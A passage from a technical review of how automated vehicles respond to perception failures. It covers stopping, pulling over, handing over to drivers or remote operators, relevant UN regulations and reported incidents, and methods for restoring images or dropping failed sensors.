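d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) · d(τ),

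where γ is the guaranteed rate of recovery. With γ = 0.5 per second, the distance falls to at most 22% of its initial value within three seconds. At the edge of the tube d is already shrinking, so the vehicle cannot leave. Further results in the paper allow for disturbances and errors in the model.

In simulated flights past uncertain obstacles, the method outperformed the filters that Berrueta and colleagues compared it with. They also used it on a full-size autonomous racing car, where it repeatedly took over from an aggressive racing line in the rain and brought the car back under control. The rain mattered in this test because it reduced grip. The monitor decides when to switch by calculating d from the vehicle's estimated state. If that estimate is wrong, the car may be outside the tube even when d indicates that it is inside. A designer could keep the car further from the edge to allow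 for the tolerated perception error, much as Fallback-Safe MPC tightens its limits, but would still need an alarm for larger errors.

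## Stopping, pulling over or handing over to a human

Every recovery plan described so far ends in one of a few physical actions. The vehicle can brake in a straight line, brake while steering along its lane, or move to the edge of the road. It can also ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, or ask someone in a control room for help. All of these rely to some extent on perception that may be faulty after the alarm, though stopping in a straight line needs much less of it than pulling over.

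### What counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre

SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with several others. J3016 calls for a fallback when a failure affects the driving or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. It also gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it treats as separate from reaching a minimal risk condition, so a stopped vehicle's formal status may depend on how it came to stop.

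ISO 23793-1 (2024), the first part of an international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, covers two types. In a straight stop the system brakes without steering, and in an in-lane stop it brakes and steers to follow the lane. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the vehicle's surroundings may end in a minimal risk condition, as any manoeuvre may, but does nothing to minimise risk along the way. They would therefore probably not accept a straight stop if the vehicle carried it out without regard to its surroundings.

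The most detailed rules in force are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads with a physical barrier between directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. A driver must be in the seat and available throughout, so the regulation describes a Level 3 system.

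### Stopping straight ahead or in lane

Stopping in a straight line needs almost no perception, because wheel-speed and inertial sensors are enough to carry it out. From 20 m/s, the car in spray takes 5.5 s and 60 m to stop at 4 m/s². But the road has to be straight too, because on a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that holds its heading drifts s²/(2 × 500) metres sideways over a distance of s metres. It uses up the 0.8 m of spare room in its lane after 28 m, and after 60 m it is 3.6 m off course, a full lane's width.

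The other hazard is the traffic behind. Suppose a second car follows 20 m back at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the second must brake at more than 13 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and reaction times and concluded that, under their assumptions, braking in this way was unsafe.

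Regulation 157 limits this danger by requiring the system to aim for braking at no more than 4 m/s² during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The system may brake harder for a very short time, such as to jolt an inattentive driver, or when there is a severe failure. It must also switch on the hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts. If an obstacle makes a collision imminent, separate rules on emergency manoeuvres allow full braking.

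An in-lane stop takes the same time and distance and solves the problem of the bend, but the vehicle has to locate its lane. If the markings are not visible, the regulation requires "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of surrounding traffic and the road layout. This is sensible when the paint is worn, but harder to follow when the camera has failed, since the same camera may have been the main source of information about the traffic. A car could store the shape of the lane from just before the alarm and steer along it, or use a map, provided it can still determine its position.

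Either way, the vehicle stops in a live lane. Under Regulation 157, the system then switches itself off and stays off at least until the next engine start, and the car may not move again without manual input.

### Pulling over

A hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane. The regulation requires the system to choose the stopping area with the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable", and a system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It may change lanes only if doing so can be expected to minimise risk and no failure limits its ability to do so safely. It also needs working sensors to the front, sides and rear.

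Whether the car in spray can pull over therefore depends on which sensors the spray has affected, and a bare alarm flag doesn't show which. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) presents a method for comparing vehicle designs in which a design can retain enough sensing overall after a hardware fault and still fail because its remaining sensors don't cover a direction that matters. The method also requires the designer to choose what the vehicle should do after each fault, because continuing to drive with reduced capability may need different sensors and computers from stopping. The case study uses an invented vehicle with illustrative numbers, so it tests the method's logic and not any real design.

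How far behind does the car need to see? When the system detects nobody in the lane it wants to enter, Regulation 157 makes it assume that a fast vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. The lane change should not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². For a vehicle approaching at speed u and a car moving at v, the conditions amount to a minimum rear view of

D = (u − v)·t + (u − v)²/(2 × 3.7) + v·h,

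where t is the other driver's reaction time, 0.4 s here, and h is the time gap that must remain, 0.5 s for a move towards a slower lane or the shoulder. In a regular lane, u is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h. On a hard shoulder it is 80 km/h or the car's own speed plus 40 km/h, whichever is lower.

Slowing down is the natural reaction to an alarm. It shortens the distance the car must see ahead, but lengthens the distance it must see behind before changing lanes. With a speed limit of 100 km/h, a car moving into a slower lane needs to see 52 m behind it at 20 m/s, and 108 m if it has already braked to 10 m/s. To enter the shoulder directly, it needs to see 12 m behind it at the higher speed and 26 m at the lower. The regulation lets the system choose whether to reduce speed before the lane change, which it should do "if deemed appropriate".

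A pull-over also takes longer. The lane change should normally not begin in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, so that other drivers have time to notice, but it can start sooner if the shoulder is about to end or a failure makes it necessary. The system should aim for at most 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration beyond what the road's curvature produces. Moving 3.5 m sideways at that limit takes 3.7 s. If the car waits the full three seconds, holds 20 m/s until it is on the shoulder and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after about 12 s and 185 m.

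The worst known outcome of a pull-over occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to clear the lane and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching about 7 mph (11 km/h). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its January 2024 report included a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the system had classified the crash as a side collision, and that it responded to such collisions by pulling over out of traffic.

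No perception alarm is known to have fired. The system detected the collision but misclassified it, then responded as if the classification were correct. A perception monitor could have helped only if it had detected that the car's model of the scene did not account for the person the car had just hit. A simpler safeguard would have been a rule like the one in Regulation 157 that keeps a stopped car still until a human moves it. That regulation did not apply to Cruise in California.

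### Handing over to the driver

A system handing over to a human still needs its own perception, because it has to keep driving until the driver is ready.

How long a driver takes to resume control depends heavily on what they were doing. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 s. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been holding a device. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took when they were under no time pressure. The median was about 4.6 s for drivers who had been monitoring the system and 6.1 s for those reading a newspaper. The fastest took about 2 s and the slowest almost 26 s. These times measure only when drivers resumed control, which may be before they understood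 why they were asked to.

The table compares these times with those for the other fallbacks, all starting from 20 m/s. The takeover rows assume that the car holds its speed until the driver has control and the driver then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s².

| Response | Time to standstill | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop at 4 m/s², with a half-second delay | 5.5 s | 60 m |
| Takeover, median for a monitoring driver, then a stop | 9.6 s | 141 m |
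| Takeover, median for a reading driver, then a stop | 11.1 s | 171 m |
| Pull-over onto the shoulder, as calculated above | about 12 s | about 185 m |
| Takeover by the slowest driver, then a stop | about 31 s | about 565 m |

If a monitoring driver takes the median time to respond, the car travels 91 m before anyone brakes, 50% farther than the whole automatic stop. A takeover is therefore a poor response to an obstacle that may be 40 m ahead. Its main advantage is that the driver may see there is no need to stop. A driver who can see through the spray can keep going, and nobody has to rescue a stranded car.

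Regulation 157 gives drivers time to respond to a request to take over, called a transition demand. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as bad weather, or a failure that affects its ability to meet the rules, and it must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. Until then it continues to drive, and it may slow down but normally may not stop. At a constant 20 m/s, the car in spray would travel 200 m during those ten seconds and another 60 m while stopping.

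Driving on for ten seconds makes sense only if the remaining perception is good enough. The regulation treats the loss of a single sensor as an ordinary failure, so the full ten-second wait applies. The system may start the manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure, and a failed sensor counts as severe only when some other influence also makes the system unsafe. To compensate, the system must match its maximum speed to its actual detection range. The minimum ranges for approval (46 m at 60 km/h, 60 m at 80 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h) assume braking at 5 m/s² on a good surface, and the system must slow down when visibility or grip is worse.

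For the car in spray, this means slowing to 16 m/s, the speed at which it can stop within its 40 m view. If it starts slowing as soon as the alarm comes and the driver never responds, it travels 164 m in the ten seconds and another 40 m while stopping, for a total of 204 m instead of 260 m. After the first second and a half, it can stop for whatever the lidar detects. The car can then safely wait for the driver to take over, but only because it has already slowed down.

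The rules are also awkward for a monitor with many false alarms. Once the system has issued a transition demand, the demand ends only when the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. In the recorded tests with a spray machine, the camera was blocked for at most four seconds. The view could therefore be clear again well before the ten seconds were over, but the car would still have to hand over or stop. This gives a manufacturer good reason not to connect a sensitive monitor directly to the transition demand. It can first use the alarm to slow the car, which the regulation lists as an acceptable way to deal with poor visibility.

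A different clause covers objects missed while the hardware is healthy: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." The manufacturer has to describe its strategy for this and convince the body that carries out the approval tests. The regulation does not prescribe a monitor or a response, but it requires the car to record each transition demand with its cause, and the start of every minimum risk manoeuvre. The listed causes include "system failure" and "unplanned event" but nothing specific to perception, so an investigator could learn that the car had issued a transition demand without learning what its monitor had reported.

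Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) depends on the driver even more, because the driver is always its fallback and its perception relies on cameras. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes that occurred while the system was in use and visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it gathers evidence to decide whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

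NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras' view has degraded and warns the driver in time. The agency reported that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

### Asking someone outside the vehicle

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, so its operator may have people help it from a remote station. J3016 distinguishes two kinds of help. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated system information or advice, such as a set of waypoints, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person brakes and steers in real time.

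Pulling over and handing over to a remote assistant both require a view of the scene, which normally comes from the vehicle's own sensors. A remote assistant can recognise a strange object that the detector could not classify, because the image is good and only its interpretation failed. If spray covers the camera, the assistant's view is blocked too.

Remote help is also too slow to replace a stop, since the person has to notice the request, understand the scene and reply over a radio link. It is better suited to getting a stationary vehicle moving again. Brettin and colleagues examine what happens if the link fails. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is somewhere it was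 not designed to drive. It might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end crash.

Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, write that operators now choose where to use remote control mainly by network quality, but that a radio link can hardly be reliable enough for the safety case to depend on it. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre on its own, with a system built for that purpose. Safety would then depend on the vehicle's own perception instead of the network. A remote operator can therefore help a vehicle continue its trip, but the vehicle still needs a fallback controller.

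Remote help can also be too slow when many cars request it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and added to the congestion. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and a backlog of requests left some waiting too long.

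As far as is known, the cars had perceived the dark signals correctly, and the requests were a precaution that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's statement does not describe a perception alarm. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Remote staffing that can handle requests arriving independently can fail when a storm or a power cut affects the whole fleet, and a perception monitor that reacts to weather would cause the same kind of surge in requests.

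### The new regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 was not written for cars like these, but in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the article, they would take effect in about a month. As of early October 2026, they are not yet law. The official notice for the new regulation, provisionally number 185, gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027.

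The draft rules take a different approach from the ten-second timetable of Regulation 157. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a co-chair of the drafting group quoted in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to choose among the fallbacks, but they must justify their choice.

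A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more modest, since it is easier to show that a stop reduced the risk than to show that no other action would have reduced it further. The 4 m/s² figure has survived in some form. The same summary records a similar change to the parallel global technical regulation, which sets that deceleration in the same table.

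### Is stopping the least risky action?

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that current designs rely too much on stopping. The usual reasoning, that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to hit anything, assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. The paper gives examples in which they could not. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not be moved out of the way.

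The example closest to a perception alarm is from Austin in 2024. Several vehicles pulled over in severe weather as a safety response, but some partly blocked the road where they stopped, including on a ramp. A police officer had to intervene, and the stationary cars made it harder for human drivers to see ahead. It is unclear from this account whether a monitor on each car prompted the stop or the operator suspended the service.

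These cases show that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues collected them from news reports, hearings and public records, and did not count the stops that caused no trouble or prevented a crash. Only seven of the eleven incidents in their table, headed "AV stopping incidents", involve a vehicle that stopped or got in the way, and one of those was a delivery robot. In the other four, a vehicle moved when it should have stayed where it was or entered an area it should have kept out of. One of these vehicles drove away from police officers. Another was the Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian, which is evidence for staying in place.

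They instead recommend a vehicle that recognises police officers and firefighters, interprets gestures and spoken instructions, and accepts guidance from people nearby or at a remote station. This would have helped at the shooting in Austin, where the car perhaps detected its surroundings well enough but did not work out what it was supposed to do. It is much less useful after a perception alarm, because a car that may have missed a pedestrian cannot be relied on to interpret a police officer's hand signals. The more a fallback depends on understanding the scene, the more likely it is to fail together with the nominal system.

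A simple stop needs few sensors, engineers can test it thoroughly, and other drivers know what a braking car with hazard lights is doing. It also reduces the harm quickly. After 2.5 s of braking at 4 m/s², the car in spray has slowed from 20 to 10 m/s and lost three quarters of its kinetic energy, well before the median driver would have taken over. Its weakness is that a car standing in a live lane remains a risk until someone moves it.

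A car that has lost part of its perception should probably slow down before deciding where to stop. At 3 m/s, with the usual delay and braking, it can stop in less than 3 m, so even a short-range sensor unaffected by the fault could guide it to the kerb. Low speed is not enough on its own, since the Cruise car was moving at little more than a running pace when it dragged the pedestrian. After any collision, the vehicle should stay still until a person has checked around and underneath it. On a motorway, crawling towards the shoulder creates much the same danger as stopping in the lane, as the rear-view distances show, so it is better to move over early if the side and rear sensors are known to be working.

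Better data on where vehicles stop would settle some of this, but the new UN rules may not produce it. In April 2026 SAE, which publishes J3016, proposed changes to the list of events that manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a reading of the draft in which manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one, but not a vehicle that reached one in an unsafe place. The draft did not define an unsafe place to stop.

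## Correcting the perception output on the spot

Stopping, pulling over and handing over control all interrupt the trip. If the vehicle could repair the faulty output within a fraction of a second, it could drive on without disrupting the traffic behind it. It can try to restore the sensor data before the detector processes it, correct the detector's output afterwards, or switch from the failing sensor or model to another. Which of these can help depends on what went wrong.

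### Matching the correction to the fault

If the monitor reports only that a camera image is out of distribution, the vehicle can't tell which correction to apply. If the cause is fog, dehazing may help. If some of the camera's pixels have died, software can fill them in or a backup camera can take over. But the image may also be sharp and show an overturned lorry. Ferreira and colleagues call this a semantic shift, in which an object from a known category has unusual attributes or appears in an unusual position. They point out that neither denoising nor a backup sensor solves this. A second camera would only send the same scene to the same model. For such cases they suggest relying on features that stay constant, for instance detecting faces when a pedestrian detector fails on people in unfamiliar winter clothes.

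Applying more image filters does not necessarily improve perception. *EgoXtreme* (2026) applied deblurring, dehazing and brightening to images from a wearable camera before a network estimated the objects' positions and orientations. A single filter generally did not help, and combining two lowered recall by about five percentage points.

Correcting an image that doesn't need it can also do harm. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, used a small detector to find regions of interest, dehazed those regions and ran a larger detector on the result. This worked in fog but made detection worse on clear images. If a camera monitor raised as many false alarms as the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, most of the images it sent to the dehazer would be ones on which the detector had made no mistake.

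### Restoring the image

A restoration network typically learns to turn images with added fog, rain or noise back into the clean originals. It suits faults that spoil the image but leave the scene ordinary, and it requires a diagnosis of the type of damage and sometimes its severity. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025), for example, adapts its dehazing to the density of the haze and reports better detection than the methods it was compared with. Where the damage has destroyed the information, the network can only fill the gap with what usually appears in such places. It may therefore show empty road behind a large water drop even if a child was standing there.

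Restoring damaged images before detection can raise or lower accuracy. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) restored artificially damaged remote-sensing images and passed them to a detector trained only on clean ones. Restoration recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the damage. In a comparison in the review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), two dehazing methods that left haze or added unstable textures lowered detection accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

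Restoring the image helps less when the detector was trained on foggy images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that dehazing generally helped a drone detector trained on clear images, but usually left it short of its clear-weather accuracy. Training on foggy images was more reliable. According to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026), Gupta and colleagues found similarly in 2024 that the restored images that looked best did not necessarily give the best detection. Carmakers have probably trained their detectors on some bad weather, so tests with clear-weather detectors may overstate how much restoration helps on the road.

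Designing the image restorer with the detector in mind may help. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points over other ways of combining a restorer and a detector on hazy and dark images. On 2,496 real driving scenes in rain, the network in *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) led to slightly better detection than an earlier rain-removal network that had over 30 times as many parameters. Two other rain-removal methods in the same comparison led the detector to miss objects and report false ones.

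Average results don't show how often restoration makes detection worse on individual images. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) added noise, motion blur, rain or defocus to 200 everyday photographs at three strengths, producing 2,400 damaged images. Each was then restored by a network specialised in that kind of damage. In 18.1% of cases the detector did worse after restoration, either missing more objects or scoring a lower F1. In one image the detector had correctly found a cow, but after restoration it reported a horse with higher confidence. In another, a photograph taken in real rain, it reported a car that did not exist after restoration. The type of artificial damage was known when each network was chosen, so a vehicle that had to guess the cause would probably do worse.

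Pham then built a check that decides whether to accept a restored image. If I_d is the damaged image and I_c the restored one, the true benefit is

B = L(I_d) − L(I_c),

where L is the detector's error measured against the correct labels. A positive B means that restoration helped. On the road there are no correct labels, so the check uses the detector's own output on the restored image as a stand-in. From these labels it calculates a gradient G, which shows how small changes to each pixel of the damaged image would affect the error. Multiplying the gradient by the change that restoration actually made gives the estimate

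B ≈ −G · (I_c − I_d).

The check calculates this for 64 regions of the image and combines the results with the number and confidence of the detections and the size of the change. It accepts the restored image only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. On the three kinds of damage absent from its training data, the check reduced the share of harmful restorations from 18.3% to 11.6%.

Many restorations help in one part of an image and hurt in another. In a separate set of noisy images, the changes to 48% of the regions that restoration altered made detection worse, and every image contained both helpful and harmful changes. Restoration could therefore help a vehicle detect several more parked cars but make it miss the pedestrian between them, and average detection performance would still improve.

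Removing the rain from 198 images of real rain raised the detector's average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. This score runs from 0 to 1, rewarding a detector for finding objects and penalising false detections. Only six images came out worse. The check accepted 8 of the 198 restorations and kept 78% of the gain, so most of the other 190 made little difference to the overall score.

Restoration is also slow. Restoring an image and running the detector took about 667 ms on the workstation graphics card Pham used, or 803 ms with the check. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 13 m in the shorter time and 16 m in the longer. Lighter restoration networks would be faster, but the check would still have to wait for the restored image.

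### Changing the label

When a detector has found an object but cannot settle on its class, the vehicle can report a broader one. Suppose the scores are 0.46 for "car", 0.44 for "truck" and 0.10 for everything else. If the classes exclude each other and the scores are honest probabilities, then

P(vehicle) = P(car) + P(truck) = 0.90.

This takes one addition, so the delay is negligible. The diagnosis must identify the object and the classes it might belong to. The motion forecast must then allow for each class, for instance by assuming a truck's length and a car's acceleration. Ferreira and colleagues propose this downgrade as an extension of earlier work on classification but do not test it.

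A broader label cannot help with a missed object, which has no label to change. Switching to one also depends on the detector being uncertain, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. In Pham's example, "animal" would have been correct for both the cow and the horse, but the detector had become more confident in the wrong label, so its confidence would not have triggered the switch. Some broader labels are also too broad to use. "Road user" covers both a pedestrian and a motorcyclist, whose possible movements over the next three seconds have little in common.

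Ferreira and colleagues also describe ways of undoing an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to fool the model. One method rules out the class the detector reported and searches for the original class. This requires the vehicle to have identified the attack, and whether the method works for other faults is an open question.

### Replacing a sensor or a model

A vehicle can also replace part of the perception system and compute the result again. If the doubt concerns a small or distant object, the vehicle can process that part of the scene at higher resolution, provided the alarm gives a location. Doing this for the whole scene may take too much time or energy. Cong and Luong found that more detail does not always lead to better driving. A second model can take over if its weaknesses differ from those of the first, but running it takes more time or computing hardware, and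 two models trained on the same data may both miss the same overturned lorry.

A backup sensor is useful when one sensor fails, if the vehicle can tell which one. Several recent studies tested this by removing all the data from one kind of sensor in nuScenes, a dataset recorded by vehicles with six cameras and a lidar. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) took BEVFusion, a widely used detector that projects camera and lidar data onto a common map seen from above, and retrained its later stages on a mixture of complete, lidar-only and camera-only examples. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) presents MoME, which has separate decoders for lidar, camera and combined data and chooses one for each possible object. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), the precision score averaged over object classes, out of 100.

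| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, before the change | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 | Essl and colleagues |
| BEVFusion, modified and retrained | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 | *Resilient Sensor Fusion* |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | *Resilient Sensor Fusion* |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.5 | *Resilient Sensor Fusion* |

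The detectors lost between 3 and 11 points without cameras and between 29 and 66 without lidar. They need distance to place an object on the road, and cameras give little direct information about it. Retraining recovered about 77% of BEVFusion's loss without cameras, but only 29% of its loss without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports the same imbalance in its detector, which kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

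A high mAP does not prove that a car can drive safely on the remaining sensor. The score counts distant parked cars as well as pedestrians in the vehicle's path, and these tests deleted one sensor's data while leaving the other sensor in perfect condition. Results for the same detector can also differ enormously between studies. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) reports an mAP of only 0.26 for CMT with cameras alone, against the 38.3 in the table, probably because the two teams used differently trained versions. A maker therefore has to test the exact version it installs.

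Having several decoders helps only if the system chooses well between them. When MoME chose by confidence score, its mAP with both sensors working fell to 33.4, because the scores of separately trained decoders were not comparable. A trained selector solved this and added only 4 ms to a detector that already took 270 ms. *SARFusion* (2026), a similar design, fell from 70.7 to 52.4 mAP when it had several branches but no selector.

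A selector that detects a dead sensor may not detect a degraded one. MoME's selector was trained on examples with a sensor missing entirely, and it hardly reacted to fog, sending 99% of possible objects to the combined decoder, compared with 94% in clear conditions. *SARFusion* also trains on degraded data and reports 69.2 mAP in fog, 7.8 points above its best competitor, CMT. But the MoME paper reports 66.3 for CMT in fog, not 61.4, and 67.9 for MoME itself, so SARFusion's real advantage may be much smaller.

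If a sensor fails only briefly, the system can estimate what the sensor would have recorded. Li and colleagues built a module that keeps the processed data from the last six frames, predicts the missing frame from them, and refines the prediction using the other sensor. They tested it by dropping camera and lidar frames independently at random. With 10% of frames missing, the CMT detector fell from 70.1 to 60.5 mAP, and the module brought it back to 68.0, recovering 78% of the loss. With half of the frames missing, CMT fell to 27.2 and the module brought it back to 44.2, recovering 40% of the loss. The module added about 16 ms per frame on average.

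These predictions extend what the vehicle has already perceived. When data are missing, the module stores its own predictions as history, so after six missing frames in a row the memory for that sensor contains only predictions. If both sensors are blank, a pedestrian who steps out during the gap cannot appear in the result.

### Driving with a damaged sensor

Accuracy on recorded images does not show whether a car would drive better. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested driving directly, in the CARLA simulator. Their method neither restores the data nor discards a whole sensor. A network estimates how unreliable each small area of the camera and lidar data is, and an area with unreliability V receives the weight

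w = e^(−ηV),

where the system learns η in training. Mud on one corner of a lens then removes little more than that corner. A second weight shifts trust between the camera and the lidar as a whole.

They tested the method on 36 routes, with damage drawn from the same kinds of fault as in training, and compared it with TransFuser, an established system that combines the two sensors without estimating their reliability. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences.

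| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

This is evidence that reweighting helps a simulated car to drive, and the method is fast, at 34 ms per frame. But the best score is below half of the maximum, and the main comparison covers only damaged sensors, so it does not show what share of the lost performance the method recovered. The system also barely detected a shift in the camera's colours, which raised its estimate of unreliability by only 10%. Tao and colleagues write that a complete outage calls for a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback policy.

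### Restoring or dropping the camera in spray

The car in spray has only a quarter of a second for a correction, even if it then brakes hard. Restoring an image and running the detector at the speed Pham measured takes 0.67 s. If the car waited that long before braking, it would need 48 m to stop. It would hit an obstacle 40 m away, at the edge of its lidar view, at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h).

The restored image might also be too unreliable to justify the delay. A restorer can work from the parts of the scene that show through a thin mist on the lens, but when spray blocks the view completely, it has nothing to recover, so any car or empty lane in its output is a guess.

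The alternative is to drop the camera and rely on lidar. A result in Essl and colleagues' *SB-BEVFusion* suggests that a bad camera image can be worse than none. On the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, speed and other properties, their retrained detector scored 0.357 in severe "camera fog" and 0.696 with the camera data removed. The comparison is fair only if they left the lidar data clear in the fog test, which the paper does not make explicit.

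These scores are too high for spray, which affects the lidar too. Lidar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a driving system that used only damaged lidar often ran red lights, even where it could have made out the shape of the road. On a main road, the car would chiefly miss the brake lights of the vehicles ahead.

Dropping the camera is still the better first response, because the lidar can show immediately whether something solid is ahead. MoME's complete detector takes 274 ms per frame, slightly longer than the car has, so the decision to brake should come from a faster method, such as the lidar algorithm in *Perception Simplex*, which took 40 ms. Restoration can run in the background while the car slows to 16 m/s, so attempting it doesn't increase the stopping distance. The car can then use the camera output if it is useful.

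### Why a corrected output needs an independent check

If the perception monitor stops raising an alarm after a correction, that is weak evidence that the output is right. The taxiing aircraft's monitor, for example, raises an alarm when an image looks unfamiliar and accepts images that resemble clean training images. A restoration network learns to produce the same kind of image. If it replaced a pedestrian with empty road, the restored image could therefore be less likely to trigger such a monitor than the original was.

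Monitors that examine the detector's output can fail in the same way, since the detector was more confident in the false horse than in the true cow. Pham acknowledges that even his check, which is designed for restored images, can be corrupted by a confident error that restoration causes, because it takes its stand-in labels from the restored image. A guarantee from conformal prediction may also no longer hold after correction if the maker set the alarm threshold on uncorrected images.

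The check should therefore use data that the correction did not use. For a restored camera image, lidar or radar can show whether something solid is on the road. The verified lidar layer described earlier suits this check within its range because it does not depend on learned models. If lidar has replaced the camera, the check has to come from another sensor. In spray, that would be radar, the only sensor that tracked the van throughout the tests by Walz and colleagues.

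The check can treat obstacles that restoration adds differently from those it removes. If the restored image shows an obstacle that the original did not, the car can slow down for it until another sensor shows that the space is empty. If an obstacle disappears after restoration, the car should keep planning around it until a sensor that can reliably detect such an object finds nothing there. This approach causes some unnecessary braking for nonexistent obstacles, like the car in Pham's example.

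A geometric check cannot confirm a corrected object class or a restored road sign. If the speed limit is in doubt, the car can keep to the lowest plausible one until it has a clear view of another sign. If the sensors roughly agree on position and speed but the check cannot settle the exact values, the car can increase its uncertainty about them. If the restored image shows an empty lane but the radar detects something in it, the car should keep slowing down.

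## Driving on with wider uncertainty

When a car can neither confirm nor correct a doubtful perception output, it can use degraded prediction, in which the nominal system keeps driving but allows for larger errors. The car can still steer round obstacles and follow its lane, which a simple braking fallback cannot do. But it still relies on the component that set off the alarm, so the method depends on a good estimate of how wrong that component may be.

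### What the planner can change

The simplest change is to draw larger outlines around the detected objects. Suppose cars parked on both sides of a street leave a gap of 3.5 m, which gives a car 1.9 m wide 0.8 m to spare on each side. If an alarm raises the margin around each parked car from 0.5 m to 1 m, the gap becomes too narrow and the car has to wait or turn back. Larger outlines protect against small errors in a detected object's position, but they don't help with objects that perception has missed, because those have no outline to enlarge.

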